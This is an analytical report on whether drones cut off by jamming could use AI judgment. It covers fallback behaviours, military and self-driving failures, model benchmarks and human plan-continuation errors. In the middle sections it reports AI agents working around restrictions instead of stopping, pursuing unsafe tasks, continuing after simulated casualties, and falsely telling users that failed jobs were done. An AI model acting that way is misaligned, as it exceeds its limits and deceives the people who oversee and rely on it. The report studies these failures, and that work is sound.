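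The Department of Defense's earlier *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect because it limits such a weapon to targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon may engage targets that no operator has selected if senior officials approve the weapon before development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

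In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The update may change or remove the directive's 2023 termination clause. The memorandum also calls for robust AI and defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". Critics think machines lack this ability, but the memorandum sets no numerical standard or test for it.

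The US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, along with fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also plans a central record of failures and near misses. For jammed drones, this record could help more than manual control, because designers choosing a fallback know little about how earlier fallbacks behaved.

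### Landing, circling, going home or blowing up

Even if the switch works and all eight drones at the bridge break off, they still have to do something next, and each of the obvious choices has a drawback.

| Fallback | What it costs | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Land or stop | The attack, and probably the drones | Provoke the fallback, then collect the drones and study their software |
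| Circle and wait | Battery power and surprise | Shoot at them, or keep up the smoke until the batteries run down |
| Return to base | The attack, at least until they can fly again | Follow them to the people who launched them |
| Self-destruct | All eight drones, and perhaps people underneath | Use a cheap trick to make an army destroy its own fleet |

Circling keeps the most options open. A drone can look again from another angle or wait for the snow to thin. If it has 30 minutes of battery left and needs 12 to get home, it can wait for 18. But an enemy who can make smoke for 20 minutes can then defeat the attack without firing. Meanwhile, the drone is flying slowly where the enemy knows to look for it.

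Returning saves the drones for another attempt, but with a 12-minute flight each way and 10 minutes to change batteries, they would take 34 minutes to get back to the bridge, and the trucks may have crossed by then. The drones also have to navigate home without satellites if the enemy is jamming those signals as well, and land near friendly troops while carrying explosives. The Tornado crew in 2003 died on the way back to base because a friendly missile battery misidentified their aircraft, and troops could make the same mistake with a small drone that can't answer a radio query.

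A civilian drone in trouble usually lands, but in a war landing may hand the drone to the enemy. Self-destruction prevents capture, but a drone that explodes in the air drops fragments on anyone below, and a drone that dives into an empty field must first identify one.

Sensible designs would combine these options. A drone might circle first, attack if a second look settles the doubt, and fly home while it still has enough power, destroying its memory instead of itself if it has to land. That would reduce the harm from false alarms, but the enemy would keep its basic advantage, because it could exploit any condition that reliably makes the drones give up and would look for the one that is easiest to create.

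Weapon makers have responded to jamming by designing some weapons to continue an attack without a signal. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. The Ukrainian quadcopters that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 could also adjust their paths and finish the attack without a signal. In both cases people had chosen the target or group of targets, often not long before, whereas a drone with machine mission command may act on a decision made hours earlier.

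Whether holding fire is the safer choice depends on how likely the target is to be friendly and how many people could die either way. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking friendly trucks would kill ten soldiers, and that letting enemy trucks cross would lead to four deaths on the near bank. If *q* is the chance that the trucks are friendly, attacking would cause 10*q* of these deaths on average and holding fire would cause 4 × (1 − *q*). Holding fire is better only when *q* is above about 29 per cent. If the drones were on a routine patrol, with nobody in danger on the near bank, even a slight doubt would justify holding fire. Where civilians are concerned, the law of war narrows this choice by requiring attackers to cancel a strike once it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one.

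An engineer can't set that threshold at the factory, since a drone's fallback may save lives on one mission and lose them on the next. The commander can set it before launch, but the commander's estimate of what is at stake can go out of date in the same way as the order.

### Cars and boats that stopped

A fallback can do harm even in peacetime. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street while carrying out a fallback. Its software was supposed to pull the car out of traffic after some kinds of collision and keep it still after others. According to the recall notice Cruise filed that November, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and so pulled the car over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still in such cases.

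That repair deals with the accident that happened, but staying still after a crash would be wrong if the car had stopped on a railway line. The fallback was easy to execute, but choosing it still required the car to understand what it had hit. The same would be true of a drone choosing between circling and going home.

Waymo, another operator of self-driving taxis, had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. In some cases, though, the cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many arrived at once that the replies were delayed. Cars waited at junctions, traffic backed up behind them, and Waymo suspended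 its service.

Asking a person for help is a good fallback when a single car meets a situation it can't handle. Suppose ten staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are stuck and a new request waits more than seven minutes. The staff and the cars are all working as intended, but the system fails because one event sent every car to the same fallback. This is a common-mode failure of the safety measure. An enemy's jammer also sends every machine to the same fallback at once, and it stops anyone from answering.

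The Wall Street Journal reported that in a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected their commands and automatically went idle as a precaution. They drifted in the way of other vessels, and sailors later warned in a report that people could have died. In a separate test that summer, according to Reuters, a software fault stalled one drone boat, and another ran into it and over its deck.

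Stopping had presumably looked cautious, as it would be for one boat on an empty sea, but these boats were among moving vessels that expected them to keep going. Neither test involved an enemy, and the crews of nearby ships had time to avoid the idle boats or tow them away. A group of boats that went idle within range of enemy guns would be easy to hit, and an enemy that had worked out what made them stop could choose where to stop them.

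## Whether general-purpose models supply the missing judgment

A time limit can stop a drone from acting on an old order, but it can't help the drone recognize that a recent order no longer fits the situation. General-purpose models might be able to do that. By late 2026 the best of them could work out unfamiliar situations that no model could handle that spring. They are much less reliable at detecting, without a hint, that a task they have begun no longer makes sense, and the most capable ones are too big to run on a small drone.

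### Working out unfamiliar rules

Hunter and Bowen denied that more data or computing power could make machine learning capable of abduction, which means inferring the best explanation. The puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this claim directly. It puts a player in a small interactive world with no stated rules or goal (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The player has to try things, guess what would explain the results, and plan around that guess.

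When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every world in it, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 70 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

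The setups differ in their harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it can remember between moves. The foundation's harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own. Even the lower score is far above March's. But a drone would need a harness of its own, so an army can't assume that either score would carry over.

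These results refute the strong form of Hunter and Bowen's claim. GPT-6 Astra was built by machine learning, and it infers rules that nobody gave it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes the foundation's findings that the system surpasses people on 96 per cent of levels and builds a precise symbolic model of each new world, in effect compact notes on what each control does. Marcus, who has long criticized the field's reliance on neural networks alone, called the system impressive and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is.

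The scores support only a narrower version of the claim. They don't show that data and computing power were enough by themselves, since changing the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's result by 37 points. A puzzle world is also much easier than a battle, because its display is exact and nobody is trying to deceive the player.

More importantly, a player in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that the rules are unknown. A drone above the captured bridge has a clear order, a familiar picture, and no cue that anything needs explaining. Petrov also had a clear reading on his screen, and he had to doubt it before he could explain it. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that machines can now explain unfamiliar situations, but it is little evidence of whether they would recognize that a situation that looks familiar needs explaining.

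### Recognition: seeing what is on the bridge

A model that misreads a scene will reason from mistaken facts, even if it reasons well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

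| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (small) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The best five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries in a family to be right. Some drop is unavoidable, because one error is enough to fail a family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in about 70 per cent of families (0.978¹⁶). It does better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.

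Asking a drone's model again about the same picture would catch few of these errors, and eight drones running the same model would tend to make them together. Buying from several companies would only partly help, because their models share some errors. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, though they rarely failed the other three.

Changing the question slightly helps more. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four questions in a family, it usually failed only one. A drone that looked at the trucks from several angles and compared its answers might therefore catch many of its own mistakes. This extrapolates from the exam, whose variants weren't new views of one scene. A good disguise would also fool the drone from every angle.

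Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, and often had trouble with objects partly hidden behind others. Extra reasoning, which has driven much of the progress elsewhere, did little to improve their visual perception. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision.

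These results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of a sample of the questions correctly, and nobody tested them for consistency. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary scenes. But people and models fail on different kinds of question. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision, where the models do worst.

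### Competence: orders that are impossible or mistaken

A competent subordinate speaks up when an order is impossible or rests on a mistake. General-purpose models can miss such problems. Even in *Humanity's First Exam*, 8 per cent of the wrong answers came from models that accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that had changed.

Small models can be far worse. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly three-billion-parameter model that Apple lets developers run on its devices. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about the properties of something that doesn't exist. It gave confident answers to 69 per cent of them, compared with 7 to 26 per cent for three other small models. On ordinary factual questions, its reported confidence was about 99 per cent whether it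 was right or wrong.

Pandey and colleagues cut confident answers to false premises from 75 per cent to 3 per cent in their test by asking the model several times and rejecting the answer if the replies disagreed. This works when a model's errors vary from one try to the next, so it would help less with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which tends to repeat them. It also multiplies the computing needed, and a small drone has little to spare.

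Telling a small model to be suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a trial of Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model from Meta, on 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. The model disputed none of the false premises under ordinary instructions. When told to challenge false premises, it disputed 74 per cent of them, but also 57 per cent of the sound questions. At those rates, if one order in twenty rested on a false premise, only about 6 per cent of the model's objections would be justified, and a commander would soon learn to ignore them.

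Larger models do better, at least when someone asks them to check. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing software tools that every successful attempt had used, such as the payment tool in a task that requires a payment. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best, going ahead with 23.5 per cent of the impossible tasks, and a small Qwen model did worst, at 73.9 per cent. Having one model plan and another execute cut the average rate from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent, so part of the weakness comes from how engineers arrange the models.

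A model that notices a problem may still not stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine leading models of the time on 90 computer tasks and found that they often pursued their goals whether or not these were feasible or safe. Smaller models looked safer only because they were less able to finish what they had started. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its own models took unintended actions on real websites, they had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. In a simulated drone survey in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), most models continued after seeing casualties.

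### Purpose: facts that change after the order

The closest evidence on obsolete orders comes from agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Researchers can change a fact while an agent is working and test whether it detects the change.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, had agents book clinic appointments. Each agent looked up where a session would take place, and the software then moved the session without notice. The page with the correct location stayed available. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, booked correctly in none of 16 trials. When the confirmation page included a reminder to check and a link to the source, it succeeded in 2 of 16. When the confirmation page displayed the new location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

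The model could use the new fact but rarely looked for it. On another task, a reimbursement limit changed after the model read the policy and before it approved an insurance claim. Here Opus 5 rechecked the limit without a prompt and got all ten claims right. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right, and nine of ten when the software displayed the current policy again. These samples are small, but they suggest that a good record on one kind of mission is weak evidence that a model will check its assumptions on another.

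Displaying the new fact helped most in the clinic test, but nobody can do that for a drone whose link is jammed. The commander's order could include a reminder to check, but such a reminder barely helped at the clinic.

Success on earlier tasks can make matters worse. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six mostly small, fast models access to a calendar, a task list and a mail service. Between two similar tasks, they changed one detail of a service, such as renaming the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests with the old field but ignored its contents, so an agent that used the old name created a meeting with nobody invited.

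| Share of final tasks done correctly | No earlier task | Earlier task, nothing changed | Earlier task, then a silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents with out-of-date experience did much worse than agents with none. They seldom consulted the documentation, and many repeated the old field name even when the current one was visible to them. With complete documentation, 347 of their 348 failed runs were silent failures, in which they told the user that the job was done. A drone that had flown ten successful strikes against the same bridge would also have plenty of experience that could be out of date.

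Announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent inspect the result after each action worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. That remedy suits a calendar, where an agent can correct a bad entry, but a drone can't reverse a strike after inspecting the result.

Sometimes a model does get evidence that something is wrong, such as an error message from a program. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took computer tasks that a model could already solve and broke one assumption behind the solution, for example by making a folder read-only. Each task could still be solved another way. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent. Telling the models what had changed recovered about 72 per cent of the loss.

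Models that spotted the change did not always act on it. GPT-5.5 and the weaker Grok-4.20 each recognized about 80 per cent of the changes, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. When weaker models failed to revise, it was often because they retried what had already failed. In a different test, *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents described how an environment worked before and after a change. They gave the same description both times in 36.3 per cent of the relevant runs, and the small model GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6 per cent.

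Training can reduce the problem. After ordinary training, a small, eight-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 11.1 per cent of Singh and colleagues' altered tasks. When half of its training tasks had similar alterations, it solved 29.5 per cent. When it also had to label each step, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, it solved 37.9 per cent. The same automated method produced the alterations for training and testing, so a real enemy's surprises would probably be harder. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat these failures as permanent.

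In all of these experiments, the goal stayed valid and only the facts or the means changed. The patient still wanted the appointment, and the user still wanted the meeting. At the captured bridge, a good subordinate would have to conclude that a strike no longer serves the goal. The clinic results suggest that a model told of the capture would draw that conclusion, but none of these studies measured how often a model abandons a valid-looking order because its purpose no longer applies.

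In *From Reliability to Fit*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) explains why such a measurement is hard. He distinguishes puzzles, such as classifying an enemy vehicle, from mysteries, such as guessing what an enemy intends, where nobody can check the answer in advance. For mysteries, he would judge whether people and machines together can keep revising their understanding of events and question whether they had the right goal. His advice suits a headquarters that uses AI to plan, but not a jammed drone, which is cut off from the people on its team.

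### What fits on a drone

The models that do best on these tests run in data centres, while a drone out of contact has only the computer it carries. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published by the research organisation GovAI in November 2026, examines what this means for armies.

Small, narrow models respond quickly enough for flight, but GovAI finds that they can't handle many of the complex decisions required in battle. Large general-purpose models can weigh context and make such decisions, but they have not yet proved reliable in variable conditions. They are also too slow for many drone tasks. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would travel 250 metres while waiting five seconds for an answer. That delay would matter little if the drone were circling the bridge, but a great deal if it were already diving at a truck.

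Memory is another limit. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. At four bits each, three billion parameters fit into 1.5 gigabytes, while a trillion would need 500. The miniature Nvidia computer on the BAE Systems test drone has at most 8 gigabytes. Better chips are heavier, cost more and drain the battery faster, which matters most on the cheap drones that armies want in large numbers.

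GovAI therefore expects the most sophisticated autonomy to arrive first through remote computers and on a few large, expensive aircraft. If hardware limits and efficiency gains continue as they are, systems as capable as today's frontier models won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. That estimate covers only whether a drone could physically carry such a model, not whether the model would run fast enough or be good at flying and fighting. By then, frontier models will presumably be more capable.

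While the link works, a drone can consult a large remote model, but it can also ask a person. If the enemy jams the link, the drone loses both and has only its small onboard model when it most needs judgment. The remote model is still valuable to an army short of pilots, because one data centre could advise many drones at once. But it doesn't help a drone that has lost its link, which is the problem that led planners to consider machine mission command.

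Small systems are improving too. The winner of the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent, and according to Faisal all the winning solutions can run offline. That means they work without an internet connection, which is much easier than running on a small drone's computer. Judging by the evidence about false premises and silent changes, small models also need the most improvement.

GovAI advises the US military to prepare to train and keep a large number of drone pilots for the foreseeable future, because AI models remain brittle in unpredictable conditions. It also recommends trying several kinds of model and computer, collecting better data for developers, and building tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions. In the meantime, it expects armies to field less robust systems, especially for non-lethal work and in places without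 civilians or friendly troops, a condition the captured bridge would not meet.

Some armies may be less selective. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which has enough onboard computing to choose targets and no hardware for a link to an operator. Russia has continued to deploy it despite civilian casualties.

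### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The companies that make the strongest models also influence where those models are used. GovAI notes that American developers may refuse to put theirs on drones in combat zones, partly because an enemy could steal a model from a captured aircraft. Anthropic had a different objection in early 2026, when it disagreed with the Pentagon over the terms of military use and refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

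Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he said that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run them and, without proper oversight, could not match the judgment of trained troops. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

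Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the military should be free to use the models for all lawful purposes. He said the Pentagon did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions. This argument is about who decides, and does not address Amodei's claim about reliability. A government can reasonably insist that its own officials judge whether a weapon is fit for use, but those officials would still need evidence that it is.

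According to TechSpot, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz thinks the United States must use AI in defence to stay competitive, but he points out that it is hard to verify that general-purpose models behave reliably when their civilian versions sometimes fail at online shopping.

Amodei's claim was about the models of February 2026, when none could make progress on ARC-AGI-3. Models have since become much better at reasoning, which weakens part of the case for refusing. The autumn's results on consistency and silent changes still support his claim about reliability, particularly for models small enough to run on an aircraft.

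## How often human subordinates notice that a plan no longer fits

The objection to machine mission command assumes that people usually notice when a plan stops making sense. Stanislav Petrov noticed in 1983, but the Patriot crew that fired on a Tornado in 2003 did not. Research on officers, pilots and doctors suggests that skilled people often carry on as the Patriot crew did, but most of it can't establish how often this happens, and very little of it tested a machine on the same task.

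### Sixteen company commanders

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) came closest to testing mission command. Four US Army battalion commanders each received a brigade order and wrote a battalion order that included a statement of intent. In each battalion, four company commanders then wrote orders for their companies and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

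An investigator studied these orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something kept the company from completing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's purpose. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. In both, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide the decision.

The battalion commanders explained what they would expect their company commanders to do. The company commanders received the same reports and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commanders then watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched their own. Sixteen officers each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes.

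People quote two results from this exercise, 53 per cent and 34 per cent. Both come from the same 32 episodes, and a third figure lies between them.

| What counts as a match | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted the response | 17 | 53% |
| The response was also substantially the same | 14 | 44% |
| The company commander also reached it by understanding the situation | 11 | 34% |

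In three of the 17 accepted episodes, the company commander planned something substantially different, but the battalion commander thought the reasoning was "along the right lines". In three others, the company commanders rightly stayed where they were, but only because they had misread the information. The lowest figure is the best guide to how these officers would handle another surprise, because misreading the information is unlikely to lead them to the right decision again.

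The sample is so small that, even if the 32 episodes were independent, a result of 11 of the 32 would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 52 per cent. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better.

A mismatch also does not always mean that an officer failed to notice that the plan no longer fit. Some officers kept to their assigned task although an event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield endangered the wider goal, which is the failure that critics expect from a drone. Others planned a move they had no time to complete, refused to act without more information, or overlooked enemy positions in the report. The standard was each battalion commander's own answer, so some of the rejected responses might have worked.

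In other ways the exercise was easier than a battle. The surprises arrived as written reports, so the officers did not have to spot them in the confusion of a fight, and they had just spent days working on the orders. The officers who succeeded began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. If the enemy were jamming their radios, they would struggle to locate those forces or coordinate with their neighbours.

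### Pilots who press on

A plan continuation error is a decision to carry on with the original plan despite cues that conditions have changed. Researchers have studied these errors most in pilots.

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board analysed 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, report that poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them. About three quarters of those decisions were plan continuation errors, according to Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*. That makes about 19 accidents, or half of the 37. In a later NASA study of 19 airline accidents, summarised by Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes for the Flight Safety Foundation, at least nine showed the same tendency.

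One of the nineteen was American Airlines Flight 1420, which crashed at Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999. The pilots knew from the start that a thunderstorm might reach the airport before they did. As they approached, controllers reported shifting winds, then gusts, heavy rain and poor visibility. The crew changed runways and then the type of approach, but kept trying to land. They forgot to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft brake, and the jet ran off the end of the runway. Eleven people died, including the captain.

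Read together, the reports clearly show that the storm had arrived, but the crew received them one at a time, while flying a difficult approach after more than 16 hours awake. Berman and Dismukes think almost any experienced pilots in the same position, knowing only what this crew knew, could have made similar mistakes.

They attribute the tendency partly to expectation, because people who expect one situation are less likely to notice signs of another. Experience can make it worse, because most risky approaches end in a safe landing and pilots gradually come to see them as less risky. Turning away is also certain to use extra time and fuel, while pressing on has only a small chance of disaster, and people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. As the approach gets harder, the crew have less attention left to consider whether it will work.

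Some of these causes, such as fatigue and worry about one's career, would not affect a drone. Others have close parallels in software. When a detail of the task had changed, the agents that Xu and colleagues tested did worse after an earlier success than with no experience. Training that rewards a machine for finishing its task could also push it to carry on with a plan that no longer fits.

Accident records can't show how often pilots notice in time, because they omit crews that turn away from a storm and crews that press on and land safely. Orasanu and Martin add that the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of a decision, since one aircraft may land safely in dangerous winds and the next may have an accident in them. If half of crew-caused accidents involved plan continuation, the tendency is a serious cause of accidents, but most pilots may still respond correctly to most changes.

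### A gorilla among the basketball players

Laboratory experiments do give rates at which people notice something unexpected. In *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), 192 people each watched a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. They had to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit walked through the players, taking five seconds to cross the picture.

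Afterwards 46 per cent of the viewers reported nothing unusual, even when the experimenters asked directly about the woman or the gorilla. In half of the videos the figures were partly transparent, which made the task harder, but a third of viewers missed the woman or the gorilla even in the ordinary videos. In a further trial, six of the 12 viewers missed the gorilla even though it stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest.

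Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something unexpected and fully visible while attending to something else. How often it happens depends heavily on the task. The gorilla was black, and 58 per cent of the people counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27 per cent of those counting the white team's. In Ulric Neisser's earlier version of the experiment, people who just watched, without counting, always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

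A military order is also an instruction to attend to some things and ignore others. A pilot searching a bridge for enemy trucks is primed to see them and may well overlook the silence of the troops on the near bank.

Expertise does not remove the problem. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments on doctors and also described one on the police. In the best known, published in 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small lung growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical growth. Twenty radiologists missed it, though eye-tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it.

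| People and task | Unexpected thing | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 radiologists looking for lung growths | Picture of a gorilla | 83% |
| 50 radiologists looking for lung growths | Large breast mass | 66% |
| The same 50 radiologists | Swollen lymph nodes | 30% |
| Police trainees in a simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 58% |
| Experienced police officers in the same stop | Gun on the dashboard | 33% |
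| 17 surgeons and trainees using an ordinary camera display | A loose screw and a misplaced nerve | 29% missed both |
| 15 surgeons and trainees with guidance drawn over the picture | The same | 93% missed both |

The comparison between the two groups of surgeons is the most useful one for armies. Computer guidance helped surgeons steer their instruments more accurately, but it seems to have drawn their attention away from everything else. A display that outlines likely targets could affect a soldier in the same way, so better aids for carrying out an order may make people worse at noticing that the order is wrong.

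Hults and colleagues warn that many of the medical studies do not cleanly test inattentional blindness, for example because participants had reason to expect other abnormalities. That matters much less to a patient or a commander than to a psychologist, because they suffer from the oversight whatever caused it. A better reason for caution is that a gorilla has no bearing on a patient's health. Radiologists noticed swollen lymph nodes far more often than the gorilla, and soldiers may likewise be better at noticing things that could kill them.

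Armies would probably struggle to select people who are good at noticing. According to Hults and colleagues, an analysis of 38 articles found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. Experience may help mainly by making more things expected. Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?* describes a sequel to the basketball video in which viewers watched for the gorilla and missed other surprises. Novelty monitors have a similar weakness. When Lee and Kang tuned monitors on one source of novelty, they improved far less on another.

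The brain may register something that a person doesn't notice. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, describes newer work that found signs of awareness in people who did not knowingly see the object. But a subordinate can't act on a warning without knowing it is there.

### When people explain the evidence away

People can also see a warning clearly and misinterpret it. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reviewed more than 1,000 incidents described in interviews by nurses, firefighters, naval officers and others. It argues that people understand events through a frame, a story that connects the facts and determines which ones seem to matter. Detecting a problem means starting to doubt the frame. People who fixate keep a mistaken frame and explain away whatever contradicts it.

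Klein and colleagues think that someone who has explained away the first few discrepancies becomes more committed to the frame, until it suddenly collapses. This contradicts a simpler theory in which small discrepancies add up until a person notices them. They suggest that experts may be especially prone to fixation because they are better at finding explanations. Their evidence is remembered incidents, which they use to generate hypotheses, not to measure how common fixation is.

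One of their cases shows why it is hard to train people out of fixation. A nurse thought that a pale, trembling newborn had low blood sugar. A quick test put the level between 45 and 90, above the danger line of 45. She repeated the test several times, got similar results, and decided that the test strips or her own technique must be at fault. She was explaining away evidence, just as a fixated person would. But a laboratory test then put the level at 25. A rule that people must abandon their theory whenever an instrument contradicts it would have harmed this baby.

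The same rule might have saved Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from a nearby airport. Crew members mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The cruiser fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered data from the ship's computers that showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack, and some read the numbers as if one were happening. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, but the captain had less than four minutes to decide and had already heard several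 reports that fitted an attack.

People fixate even when they have hours to think, so time pressure was not the whole problem. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American team watched a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours. They had intelligence that the Islamic State would use a car of that type in another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The team interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for a bombing, and an American strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

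Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, blamed errors in execution combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the strike, though only to someone looking for one. He recommended that strike teams include a person whose job is to question the team's conclusions.

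A more recent case supports the same conclusion. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier they were escorting in the Red Sea for an incoming missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation listed among the causes a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, its term for speaking up firmly when a colleague may be making a mistake.

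These three cases were selected from disasters, so they can't show how often crews get such decisions right. They do show that putting a trained person in charge does not always prevent an attack on the wrong target. In the Vincennes case, the computers had the correct altitude, and the error arose as people read it and passed it on.

### What Petrov drew on

Petrov had the opposite problem, because his computer gave a false reading and rated it highly reliable. He doubted it partly because it showed only five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new and thought that its makers had rushed it into service, and radar on the ground had not picked up any missiles.

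In later interviews Petrov said he had never been sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even. He thought his training as an engineer had helped, and that colleagues with a purely military background would have passed the alarm up the chain of command. If he was right, his case is evidence that some people notice when a plan no longer fits, but also that many of his fellow officers would not have acted as he did.

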